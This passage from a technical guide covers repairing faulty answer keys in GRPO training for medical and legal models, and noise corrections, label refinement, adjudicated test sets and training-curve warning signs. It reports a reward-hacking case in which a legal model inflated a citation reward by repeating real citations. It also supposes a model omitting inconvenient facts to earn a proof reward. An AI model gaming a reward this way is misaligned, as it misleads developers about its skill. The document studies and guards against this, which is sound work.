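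For many questions, a model can both commit to an answer and report the disagreement. It can recommend A, say that a substantial minority of specialists prefer B, and name the fact that would change the recommendation. Damani and colleagues' reward already favours committing to an answer and giving a calibrated probability that it is correct, and a rubric can cover the minority view and the deciding fact. The developer must decide how much weight to give each part, which depends on who will use the answer. A judge's clerk drafting a ruling needs a position and the best argument against it, whereas a lawyer advising a client should put the odds first.

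## Repairing, removing or correcting for faulty answers

Once an audit has found faults in a key, a developer can relabel the questions, delete them, change the rule that turns the key into a reward, or train on the faulty key with an algorithm that allows for errors. Relabelling takes the most time from experts. Using an algorithm that allows for errors takes much less, because it needs only an error rate instead of a list of wrong answers. But an algorithm given only the error rate treats all questions alike, even though only some of the keyed answers are wrong.

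### What each choice costs

In this invented example, an answer key covers 10,178 questions, the number in Med-RLVR's training set, and 814 of its answers (8%) are wrong. An automatic screen flags 1,500 answers, of which 611 are wrong (three-quarters of all the errors) and 889 are right. An expert takes three minutes to check each question.

| Choice | Further expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|
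| Relabel | 150 hours, with two experts on each flagged question | 10,178 questions, 2.0% of them wrong if the experts make no mistakes |
| Delete everything flagged | None | 8,678 questions, 2.3% of them wrong |
| Change the reward | 25 hours for five experts to answer 100 contested questions once | Depends on the new reward |
| Use a corrected algorithm | 15 hours to estimate the error rate from 300 questions | 10,178 questions, 8% of them wrong |

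Deleting questions with faulty answers leaves a key almost as clean as relabelling them does, so relabelling is worth the effort mainly when the questions are hard to replace, as they often are. A screen flags questions on which a model disagrees with the key. These tend to be difficult, so deleting them makes the training set easier. If the faults all come from one revised guideline, deletion can also remove every question about a disease.

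Relabelling without experts is cheaper but adds new errors, as the MedCalc-Bench audit showed. When Zhu and Kang repaired database queries, a third researcher had to resolve a disagreement only twice. But disagreements about database queries are easier to resolve than those about treatment decisions, because anyone can run a query and look at the result.

A developer who changes the reward has to know why no single answer fits the question. The earlier remedies that change the reward were giving credit for abstaining, accepting any answer on a list of alternatives, and rewarding the model for stating accurate probabilities.

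### Deriving the backward correction

Cai and colleagues start from two known error rates, the false positive rate f and the false negative rate m. A correct rollout earns an average reward of 1 − m, and an incorrect one earns an average of f. Without these errors, the averages would be 1 and 0.

Subtracting f from every reward brings the incorrect average to 0 and the correct average to 1 − f − m. Dividing by 1 − f − m then brings the correct average to 1:

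corrected reward = (r − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here r is the observed reward, 0 or 1. The denominator is Youden's J, and the method requires it to be positive.

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the denominator is 0.7. An accepted rollout gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14.

- A correct rollout passes 80% of the time, so its average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1.
- An incorrect rollout passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

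The rewards are right on average, but each one is still unreliable, and they vary more as the denominator gets smaller. This is why the method did worse when Cai and colleagues deliberately gave it error rates that were too high.

### How standardising cancels it

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the correction completely. Subtracting f from every reward also lowers the mean by f, so each reward's difference from the mean stays the same. Dividing every reward by 0.7 divides both that difference and the standard deviation by 0.7, so their ratio stays the same.

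In the group of eight with three matches, three of the corrected rewards are 1.29 and five are −0.14. Their mean is 0.393 and their standard deviation is 0.692. The advantages are (1.29 − 0.393)/0.692 = +1.29 and (−0.14 − 0.393)/0.692 = −0.77, the same as without the correction.

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found the same in practice. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, on school mathematics problems, using rewards with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1. The model scored 75.7% without the correction, 75.4% with it, and 78.4% when all rewards were right.

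Both teams therefore change the standardising step. Cai and colleagues subtract the other rollouts' average reward and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate how much the true rewards would have varied by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that the verifier's errors would have added. When they used this estimate in place of GRPO's standard deviation, the model in their test reached 77.9%.

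### A change of learning rate

Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' method as "effectively a change in learning rate". This is algebraically correct when the error rates are the same everywhere. Subtracting the group average cancels the subtraction of f, leaving only the division by 0.7, which makes every update 1.43 times as large without changing its direction.

Even that may overstate the effect. Cai and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so multiplying all gradients by 1.43 makes little difference. The correction does strengthen the reward relative to the penalty for diverging from the reference model, but that penalty was very small in their runs.

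El Mansouri and colleagues' other experiments are a clearer case. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction only multiplied the reward term by 1/J. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems solved.

| Model | False positive and false negative rates | Multiplier | No correction | With correction | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
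| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.43 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4 and 0.5 | 10 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.43 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 and 0.5 | 10 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 65.7 |

The third row shows an odd result: with the correction, Llama did 5 points better on faulty rewards than on correct ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the original settings gave the reward too little weight. If so, multiplying correct rewards by 1.43 would also have helped, but they do not report that control.

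The correction also helped when the errors came from real reward models, which are trained to score answers. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates using the right answers for 20% of the data. Accuracy rose by 2 to 7 percentage points in mathematics under Dr. GRPO, and by 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other on programming problems. One expert would need about 100 hours to check 20% of a key of 10,178 medical questions, although a sample of a few hundred would give a usable estimate.

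Cai and colleagues report a much larger effect that a change of learning rate cannot easily explain. They made a verifier's errors depend on the format of the answer. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a safe format and 45% of those in a risky format, and accepted 20% of incorrect answers. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% across six mathematics tests. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, and training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%.

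J was positive for both formats, so according to Rad and colleagues' equation, the uncorrected model should have improved, only more slowly. It got worse instead, which suggests that training was unstable. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which the uncorrected run presumably kept. Repeating the uncorrected run without that division would show how much of the gain came from the correction.

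### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues' second method, the forward correction, doesn't require the false positive rate, which is often hard to measure. It gives each accepted rollout a fixed weight of m in the update and each rejected rollout a fixed weight of m − 1. With m = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8.

- A correct rollout passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.
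- An incorrect rollout passes 10% of the time, so its average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7.

On average, training lowers the probability of incorrect answers and has no direct effect on correct ones. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, the probability that incorrect answers lose goes to the correct ones.

The two weights are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 with 0.8 subtracted from each. In plain policy gradient, subtracting a constant does not change the average update, so the expected direction is the same as with uncorrected rewards. The constant does change the updates from individual groups. If all eight rollouts fail, GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction gives each rollout −0.8 and pushes the model away from what it wrote. These pushes cancel over many samples, but on a question with an inactive wrong label they add noise that GRPO would not.

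To estimate m during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the rejected rollouts to a second verifier, a small language model. Suppose the first verifier accepts 600 rollouts and rejects 1,000, and the second overturns 20 of the 100 rejections it checks. Then about 200 of the 1,000 rejections were mistaken, and m is 200/(200 + 600) = 0.25. The calculation assumes that every accepted rollout was correct, which is false when the keyed answer is wrong.

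With a real rule-based verifier for mathematics, the second verifier and the forward correction together raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points in four models. The second verifier alone improved only one of them. These gains concern cases where the rule-based verifier rejects a correct answer because of its unexpected form, which is the kind of error Cai and colleagues designed the method to handle.

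### Giving less weight to lopsided groups

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, started from a different problem, that of rollouts that reach the keyed answer by faulty reasoning. Their method, S-GRPO, multiplies all the advantages in a group by one weight. The developer first assumes a probability p that any given reward is wrong. If a share s of the rollouts earned the reward, the estimated true share is

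t = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

limited to values between 0 and 1. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the weight is

w = (1 − 2p) √(t(1 − t)) / √(s(1 − s))

For a group of eight answers and an error rate of p = 0.15, S-GRPO uses a weight of 0.70 with four matches, 0.68 with three, 0.57 with two and 0 with one. A single match gets no weight because the error rate alone would produce about one.

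In the earlier example where a clerical error made doxycycline the keyed answer, the only matching rollout got an advantage of +2.65. S-GRPO would cancel that update, but it would also cancel the update when a lone rollout finds a correct answer that the model rarely gives. If ampicillin were the keyed answer, two rollouts would match and 57% of the update would remain. If the key were an outdated answer that half of the rollouts give, the update would get the largest weight available. S-GRPO therefore protects against wrong keys that few rollouts match, which already do the least harm under GRPO. This follows from the formula, and Shen and colleagues did not test wrong keys.

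In mathematics, S-GRPO raised average accuracy from 51.5% to 56.0% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 8.3% to 9.8% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. These figures average the three best checkpoints of each run, which inflates the scores of both S-GRPO and plain GRPO. When Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards at random, plain GRPO made no visible progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. That run was too short to show whether the model trained with plain GRPO could not learn or was only learning slowly.

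### Five algorithms on a half-wrong key

Zhu and Kang tested algorithms of this kind on wrong keys instead of unreliable verifiers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems of which half had a wrong keyed answer, using plain GRPO and five alternatives:

- the forward correction
- Dr. GRPO
- truncated importance sampling, which allows for small differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them
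- DAPO, which discards groups with equal rewards and loosens the cap on increases in probability
- SAPO, which adapts the cap

No alternative beat plain GRPO by more than 2 percentage points on every test. All of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on a correct key, and none solved more problems when the model had several attempts. On the database queries with human errors, the forward correction gave no consistent improvement, and with one large model it did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

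Poor estimates of the error rate cannot explain the result, because Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true rates. But the setting breaks two of the correction's other assumptions. The correction assumes that every question has the same chance of an error, but here the chance was either 0% or 100%, depending on the question. It also assumes that the verifier treats all incorrect rollouts alike, but a wrong key rewards one particular mistake and rejects the others.

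Backward correction still rewards the wrong answer on a wrongly keyed question. If 10% of the answers in a key to two-choice questions are wrong, both error rates, averaged over the key, are 0.1, and the correction turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 1.125 and −0.125. On a wrongly keyed question, the wrong answer then earns 1.125 and the right one −0.125, so the gap in favor of the wrong answer grows from 1 to 1.25.

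On that one question, the actual error rates are both 1. The formula then gives (r − 1)/(1 − 1 − 1) = 1 − r, which correctly reverses the reward. Cai and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a positive denominator. A developer who knew the rates for that question would also already know that its keyed answer was wrong, and could just relabel it.

Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains when errors depend on the content of a rollout beyond its correctness, and they leave reliability models for individual cases to future work. Their methods suit a verifier that makes random errors in reading answers, but when an audit finds wrong keys, correcting for them requires a method that can distinguish between questions.

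### Letting the model rewrite the key

Online Label Refinement, the correction method that Yang and colleagues based on the early phase of training, distinguishes between questions by using the model's own answers to decide which labels to replace.

1. For the first five passes through the data, train on the key as it stands. On each pass, record the most frequent answer to each question (the majority answer) and the share of rollouts that gave it.
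2. Fit a straight line to those shares. The question meets the first condition if the line rises by more than 0.05 per pass.
3. Check whether the current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority so far. If it is, the question meets the second condition.
4. If both conditions hold, reward the majority answer on this pass. Otherwise reward the original keyed answer.
5. Repeat the test on every later pass.

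Suppose the majority answer to a question appears in 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of eight rollouts over five passes. A line fitted to these shares rises by 0.10 per pass, so the answer replaces the key if it was the same in all five passes. A majority answer that stays at 4 of eight never replaces the key, however often it recurs. Requiring a rise is meant to identify answers that become more common as the model gets better at the subject.

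Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong labels | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, plain GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
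| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

When half of the labels were wrong but inactive, refinement restored the accuracy that the model reached with 10% wrong. It also did better than ignoring the key and rewarding the majority answer from the start, which gave 36.9% accuracy. In the run where 50% of the labels were wrong and active, the majority answer was right more than 90% of the time on questions that met both conditions and less than 70% on the rest. Dropping either condition made the selection about 20 percentage points less accurate. The method needs a reasonable number of correct labels to begin with. When 90% of the labels were wrong and active, the model's accuracy ended about where it had started.

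The method requires no experts, only computing time. It relies on the model becoming more accurate on its own, which may not happen when a guideline has been revised.

Suppose an auditor has updated the key to a new recommendation, but the model still gives the old one in five of eight rollouts. If the other three give the new answer, GRPO rewards them, the old answer becomes rarer and its trend line slopes downwards, so refinement leaves the new key in place. If the new answer never appears, the question produces no update of its own, and the model's answer depends on what it learns from other questions. Some of those may have unrepaired keys that still reward the old guideline. The old answer could then appear in 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 rollouts over five passes. Because its trend line rises by 0.0625 per pass and the majority answer has not changed, the method replaces the correct new key with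 the old answer, which training then rewards.

This is an inference from the published rule, as Yang and colleagues did not train on revised guidelines. Their proof does not cover this case because it assumes the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label. The risk is greatest when the model gives the old answer often but not always. If it gives the old answer in all eight rollouts, the line is flat and the rule does not replace the label.

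A developer can avoid the problem by locking every keyed answer that an expert has checked and refining only the rest. For questions that depend on a recently revised rule, it would be even safer to have the method propose replacements and let an expert decide.

### Replacing the legal key with encoded statutes

For some legal questions, a developer could write the statute as code instead of storing answers. A program then works out the answer from the facts, or a proof checker verifies each step of the model's derivation and gives a reward if every step holds. As early as the 1980s, researchers in London encoded large parts of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program.

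For example, a few lines of code can express Florida's rule barring recovery for plaintiffs more than 50% at fault. The program can then produce thousands of questions with different figures and answer them without a lawyer.

A proof checker can verify that a conclusion follows from the encoded rules and the stated facts. It catches arithmetic errors, skipped conditions and steps that no rule supports. It also avoids the false positives that language models give as verifiers when they accept an answer because its wording sounds right.

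The checker is reliable only if the rule is encoded correctly. Florida's bar on recovery by plaintiffs more than 50% at fault does not apply to medical negligence claims. If the person who writes the code overlooks that exception, the answer key will be wrong for every malpractice question in which the plaintiff is mostly at fault, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong answer. The misspelt variable in the MedCalc-Bench code caused the same kind of error. If the model being trained tends to overlook the same exception, it will be rewarded for doing so.

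If the model itself translates a written case into formal facts, it can earn the reward by leaving out an inconvenient fact and giving a valid proof from the rest. The developer should set the formal facts in advance or check the translation separately. Some legal terms have no formal test. For example, the British Nationality Act requires applicants for naturalisation to be of good character, which an official must decide before code can record the decision. Questions that depend on reasonableness or good faith still need an answer key written by lawyers, or a reward that allows for disagreement.

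When a law is encoded as a program, someone can change the rule once after an amendment and the program recomputes the answers. The code must keep both the old and new versions, and the provision that determines which events each one governs. When a court reinterprets a phrase, the text of the law stays the same, so a search for amendments won't find the change, and a lawyer has to decide whether the code is still right.

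A team would have to test a model against lawyers' answers to ordinary written questions to find out whether rewards based on statutes written as code train a better legal model. A high score against the code would not be enough, because a model trained on it also learns its mistakes. The comparison should also include the hours lawyers spend writing and checking the code. Encoding suits tax, benefits and limitation periods, where a few rules decide many cases. If a statute comes up in only ten questions, having a lawyer answer them is quicker.

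### Matching the remedy to the fault

For each fault, the table lists the most reliable remedy first, then a fallback for developers who lack the time or information to use it. The corrected algorithms appear in only one row because random verifier error is the only fault that meets their assumptions.

| Fault | Remedy | What it requires | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered wrong answers | Relabel | Two experts who agree, with a source | Delete the flagged questions |
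| Wrong answers from one formula, script or misread source | Correct the cause and recompute every answer that depends on it | An index of questions by rule | Suspend all of those questions |
| Question with no correct answer | Make abstention the keyed answer | Instructions that allow the model to abstain | Delete |
| Outdated answer | Add the date and pair the old question with a current one | The new rule and when it took effect | Suspend until an expert has checked it |
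| Answer that holds in one place | Name the place in the question | The source of the question | Delete if the model will not work there |
| Correct but incomplete answer | Add the other valid answers | An expert's list of alternatives | Give partial credit for equivalent answers |
| Contested item | Reward an accurate account of the split, or accept any defensible answer | Several experts and a second round | Delete, and check for overconfidence |
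| Random verifier errors | Improve the verifier | A sample of its mistakes | Train for longer, or use the backward or forward correction |
| Wrong answers that nobody has located | Audit further | Expert time | Online Label Refinement, with checked answers locked, if the model is usually right on the subject |

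## Detecting a faulty key during and after training

Even after an audit and repairs, a key will usually contain some undetected wrong answers. A test taken from the same source won't reveal their effect on the model, because it has the same faults. Suppose that 10% of the keyed answers are wrong in both the training set and the test, all because of one withdrawn guideline. An expert who answers every test question correctly scores 90%, while a model that has learned the withdrawn guideline along with everything else scores 100%. Only an adjudicated set, checked by experts and kept out of training, ranks the expert above the model.

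### How a shared error distorts the score

Let e be the share of test answers that are wrong. On those questions, let c be the probability that the model gives the wrong keyed answer, and a the probability that it gives the right one. Then

score against the key − true accuracy = e(c − a)

The test scores a model too low if it mostly gets these questions right and too high if it has learned the errors. In this invented example, e is 10%.

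| | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly keyed questions | 70 | 80 |
| Wrongly keyed questions: gives the keyed answer | 10 | 80 |
| Wrongly keyed questions: gives the right answer | 65 | 10 |
| Score against the key | 64 | 80 |
| True accuracy | 69.5 | 73 |

The developer sees a gain of 16 points, but the true gain is 3.5. A developer who knows the key's error rate e from an audit can also spot a score that is too high. If the key is wrong on 10% of the test questions and the model scores 95%, the model must be giving the key's wrong answer on at least half of those questions.

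In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on MedCalc-Bench, a set of clinical score calculations. Graded against the original key, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4%, which the researchers estimate is 16 to 23 percentage points too low.

Two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained on the original key and one on the recomputed key, differed by almost 9 points when scored against the recomputed key. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, both copies started at 28%. Late in training, the copy trained on the recomputed key averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. On MedQA and two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench, the gap was about 1 point.

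The 50 questions come closest to an adjudicated set, and they show that the recomputed key's advantage is not just agreement with Gemini. But the team picked them from the questions on which the two keys differed most, so 13.5 points is not an estimate for ordinary questions. The published 95% interval for the 51.9%, from 50.5% to 53.3%, is also far too narrow for a sample of 50, apparently because it covers only the variation between the 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that the team averaged. The choice of 50 questions adds uncertainty of about 14 points either way to each copy's score.

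### Using an adjudicated set

1. Freeze the set before training starts. It should contain a random sample of questions, plus extra ones on rules that have changed recently. Keep part of it sealed until the end, because a developer who picks the best of many checkpoints on one set will overestimate that checkpoint.
2. At regular intervals, measure accuracy on the set and plot it beside the average training reward. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the model is learning something that the experts' answers do not support.
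3. Split the results by topic, by the date on which the rule took effect and by jurisdiction.
4. List the training questions on which the model's rollouts confidently and repeatedly contradict the key, and send them back to the experts.

The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on n questions is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, that is 9 points either way for 100 questions, 4.5 for 400 and 3 for 887. Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions is more precise, because only questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If those make up 10% of a set of 400, the margin for the difference is about 1.96√(0.10/400), or 3 points.

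Splitting the results by topic quickly reduces this precision. With ten topics of 40 questions each, the margin for each topic is 14 points, so a slow decline in one topic will not show. But when a model learns a superseded rule, its answers to questions on that rule change by much more than that. If it gave the old answer to 3 of 20 such questions before training and to 16 of 20 afterwards, 20 questions are enough to show the change. Twenty questions on each recently revised rule are therefore more useful than 20 extra questions spread over the whole subject.

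The developer should also have someone regularly check a few dozen rewarded rollouts. The second verifier that Cai and colleagues use during training reviews only rejected rollouts, so it finds false negatives but not false positives. Egashira and colleagues found that the false positive rate can rise as the model learns what the verifier accepts, so a check before training is not enough either.

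### Choosing questions to send back

One simple screen is to check whether a model can reach the keyed answer at all. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) did this for science and mathematics questions before reinforcement learning. A large model answered each question once, and a second model compared the result with the key. About 80% of the questions passed. The large model then answered the rest four more times, and a question passed if any of the four answers matched the key, which added another 8%.

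This rule mainly removes keys that the model cannot produce as answers. A wrong key that the model gives a quarter of the time has a 76% chance of passing (1 − 0.75⁵), and wrong keys of this kind are the ones that do harm in training. A better check compares the keyed answer with the strongest competing answer. *DE-Venus* (2026) adds such a comparison to Yang and colleagues' Online Label Refinement. The combined method replaces a label only if the competing answer passes fixed reliability thresholds and beats the current label by a set margin. In medicine and law, developers can use the same test to select questions for expert review instead of changing the key automatically.

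Developers should save and screen the rollouts from the first pass, because training on a wrong key can teach the model to agree with it. Suppose that on the first pass, five of eight rollouts give the right answer and two give the wrong answer in the key. By the fifth pass, GRPO may have raised the wrong answer to seven of eight, so the rollouts now agree with the key. Screening the first pass will still miss an outdated key that the model agreed with from the start. Only the adjudicated set or an index of questions by rule can reveal that kind of error.

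Keeping only examples with a low loss, a popular method from supervised training, fails in RLVR. The method assumes that examples the model already fits well have correct labels, but in RLVR a low loss often means only that all the rollouts matched the key or none did. Yang and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems, half of which had active wrong labels. Training only on low-loss problems gave an average accuracy of 18.1%, compared with 35.5% for training on all the problems and 24.8% before training.

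The experts should also get some unflagged questions, mixed in without any marking. In *A Data-Centric Framework for Intraoperative Fluorescence Lifetime Imaging for Glioma Surgical Guidance* (2026), a neuropathologist re-examined brain tumour samples without knowing which ones the model had flagged as doubtful, and changed the label for 6 of 12 flagged samples and 4 of 11 unflagged ones. If the review had covered only flagged samples, the team might have concluded that half of their labels were wrong. Because the pathologist also changed labels on unflagged samples, much of the change could be the pathologist's own inconsistency, but the samples are too few to tell how much.

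### Warning signs in the training curves

Developers can monitor several quantities without expert answers, including entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Zhu and Kang recorded these quantities while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong answers in the key.

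| Sign | What Zhu and Kang measured | Does it occur in healthy runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher training reward | 149% higher on average than with a correct key | Yes, reward rises whenever training works |
| Lower entropy | 9% lower on average than with a correct key | Yes, it seems to fall more slowly with a correct key |
| Shorter answers | 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than with a correct key | Sometimes, for instance when a model drops needless text |
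| Lower pass@k for k above 1 | Up to 6.1 points below the untrained model | Not in their run with a correct key |
| Early peak in accuracy | Peak near step 200, then decline, while the run with a correct key improved until about step 600 | Yes, if training goes on too long |

The first three comparisons need a matching run on a correct key, which a developer with an unaudited key does not have. The developer can run a smaller comparison by auditing a few hundred questions, training on them once with the original answers and once with the corrected ones, and comparing the curves.

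The rise in reward also depends on the kind of error. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers were the untrained model's own mistakes, so the model could easily earn rewards by repeating them. A key full of answers the model never gives would lower the reward, because more groups of rollouts would contain no match. An unexpectedly high reward on a supposedly hard topic and a reward that stays near zero are both reasons to check the key.

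A smooth reward curve does not show that the key is sound either. In the database experiment, Zhu and Kang trained for ten passes because the reward had stopped improving for every model by then, including the models trained with the uncorrected key, which were less accurate than the others.

Low entropy can also have causes other than a faulty key. Berger, Bergau and colleagues (*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, 2025) saw sharp drops in entropy, repetitive answers and falling scores in early runs on chest X-rays. They treated these as signs of unstable training and eliminated them by limiting update size and penalising distance from the starting model, without changing the labels.

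In mathematics, the most informative of these signs is a pass@k below that of the untrained model, which means that the trained model no longer finds some answers it used to find. But Yue and colleagues, whose work Zhu and Kang cite, saw untrained models overtake trained ones at large k even when the keys were correct. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k is nearly useless because eight guesses among four options will usually include the right one.

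### Chest X-rays labelled in two ways

Berger and colleagues' main experiment shows how a rising score can mislead when the test uses the same labelling convention as the training data. They started with MedGemma-4B, a 4-billion-parameter medical model that reads images. They first used SFT to train it on 2,000 chest X-rays with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5, which had been given the correct labels. They then trained it with GRPO on another 1,000 X-rays, with four rollouts per image. The reward was the number of findings listed by both the model and the key, divided by the number listed by at least one of them.

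The training labels and one test set, from Stanford, used the 14-category CheXpert scheme. The other test set, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had its own labels, which the team reduced to nine categories that both schemes share. F1 combines the share of the model's reported findings that are in the key with the share of the key's findings that the model reports. The table gives macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

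| Test | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 14 categories, 518 images | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| NIH, 9 categories, 488 images | 0.243 | 0.299 | 0.243 |
| CheXpert, the same 9 categories | 0.302 | 0.264 | 0.274 |

GRPO raised the model's score on CheXpert by 23% and lowered its score on NIH by 19%. Berger and colleagues conclude that GRPO had aligned the model with CheXpert's labelling convention rather than with features of disease that hold everywhere. A developer who tested only on CheXpert would have missed the decline on NIH.

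The last row, calculated here from the published category scores, weakens this account. On the nine categories that both tests cover, the CheXpert score barely rose. About two-thirds of the total gain came from one other category, lung opacity, where F1 went from 0.161 to 0.743. Lung opacity is a broad label that overlaps with specific ones such as consolidation and edema, so the decision to add it may well follow convention. But the NIH test does not include lung opacity, so the results cannot show whether the model's new way of applying the label would fail on NIH data.

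GRPO may also have partly undone the SFT. The untrained model already scored 0.748 on lung opacity, and the final model's overall score is close to the untrained model's on both tests. But on the NIH images, the untrained model never correctly identified a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), while the final model had an F1 of 0.317 in that category.

The two test sets also differ in their patients and equipment. The researchers give no margins of error, which could be wide for rare findings. Software extracted both sets of labels from radiologists' reports, so neither test set is adjudicated. Radiologists could label the same NIH images under both conventions to separate the explanations. If the drop disappeared under CheXpert's rules, the convention would be the cause. If it remained, the patients, the equipment or a real loss of skill would be more likely causes.

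### A legal model that repeated its citations

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, report a clearer case, in which a reward rose sharply while the skill it was meant to measure hardly changed. They trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese court cases, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The main rewards were for getting the legal tasks right. In one experiment they added a reward for authentic citations, equal to the share of citations in the model's reasoning that matched a real provision.

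| | After SFT | GRPO with the citation reward throughout | Citation reward withdrawn when progress stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

The model had learned to raise its reward by repeating real citations. A response that cites two real provisions and two invented ones earns 0.5. If it cites one of the real provisions six more times, eight of its ten citations are real and it earns 0.8, even though it still cites both invented provisions.

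A rough calculation from the averages suggests that repetition explains most of the increase. After SFT, the average response had about 1.7 genuine citations and 1.5 invented ones. If 1.5 of the later 12.46 citations had been invented, the reward would have been about 0.88. The further rise to 0.934 suggests that the model also invented somewhat fewer provisions.

The check used the authenticity of citations as a proxy for sound legal reasoning, and the model raised its score by repeating citations without reasoning any better. This could have happened even if the check had identified every citation correctly, so the fault was not a wrong key. Counting each distinct provision once would remove the benefit of repetition, but a model could still add real provisions that are irrelevant to the case.

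It is less certain that the citation reward held back the model's legal skill. In the main experiments, GRPO with only the task rewards raised the average score on the same benchmark from 0.7667 to 0.7684, so the statute score might have stayed flat even without the citation reward, and the experiment has no control run to test this. The third column's lead of 0.012 comes from one fixed subset of cases and is reported without a margin of error.

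### When to stop a run and audit again

Hu and colleagues' method for withdrawing a reward can serve as a stopping rule. They regularly test the model on a development set, which contains questions outside both the training and test sets, and track the best score so far. If the best score so far has risen by less than a chosen amount over the last four evaluations, they withdraw the extra reward and return to the best checkpoint from when that reward was active. On their main benchmark, the full method scored 0.7786, compared with 0.7718 without the return to an earlier checkpoint.

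When the training key is doubtful, the development set has to be adjudicated. If it contains the same errors as the training key, the score will keep rising as the model learns them, and the rule will never stop the run. The required improvement should also exceed the noise, which is about 3 points for 400 questions by the earlier calculation. A run that improves by less than that between evaluations needs a larger development set or longer gaps between evaluations.

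The following thresholds are suggestions based on the calculations above, and nobody has tested them in medicine or law.

1. **Stop the run** if the training reward is still rising but the best adjudicated score has not improved by more than the margin of error over four evaluations. Return to the best checkpoint.
2. **Suspend one rule's questions** if the model moves towards a superseded answer, even when overall accuracy is rising. If six of 20 questions switch to the old answer and none switches away from it, chance is an unlikely cause: six switches would all go the same way only about 3% of the time.
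3. **Audit one source again** if experts change flagged answers much more often than the unflagged ones mixed in with them. If they change 30% of the flagged answers and 5% of the others, the flags are finding real errors. If both figures are high, the experts' instructions need attention before the key does.
4. **Audit the whole key again** if the model's score on an ordinary test is higher than the audited error rate should allow, or if accuracy on the adjudicated set falls in several unrelated topics at once.
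5. **Check the reward itself** if it rises while answers become repetitive, much shorter or much longer. Someone should read 50 of the highest-scoring rollouts, which would have exposed the repeated citations within minutes.

A developer who corrects a fault in the key should restart from a checkpoint saved before the model learned it. If no such checkpoint exists, they should run a short round of SFT on the corrected answers before any further GRPO. They should then add new questions on the faulty rule to the adjudicated set, since they may have used the old ones to choose the checkpoint.
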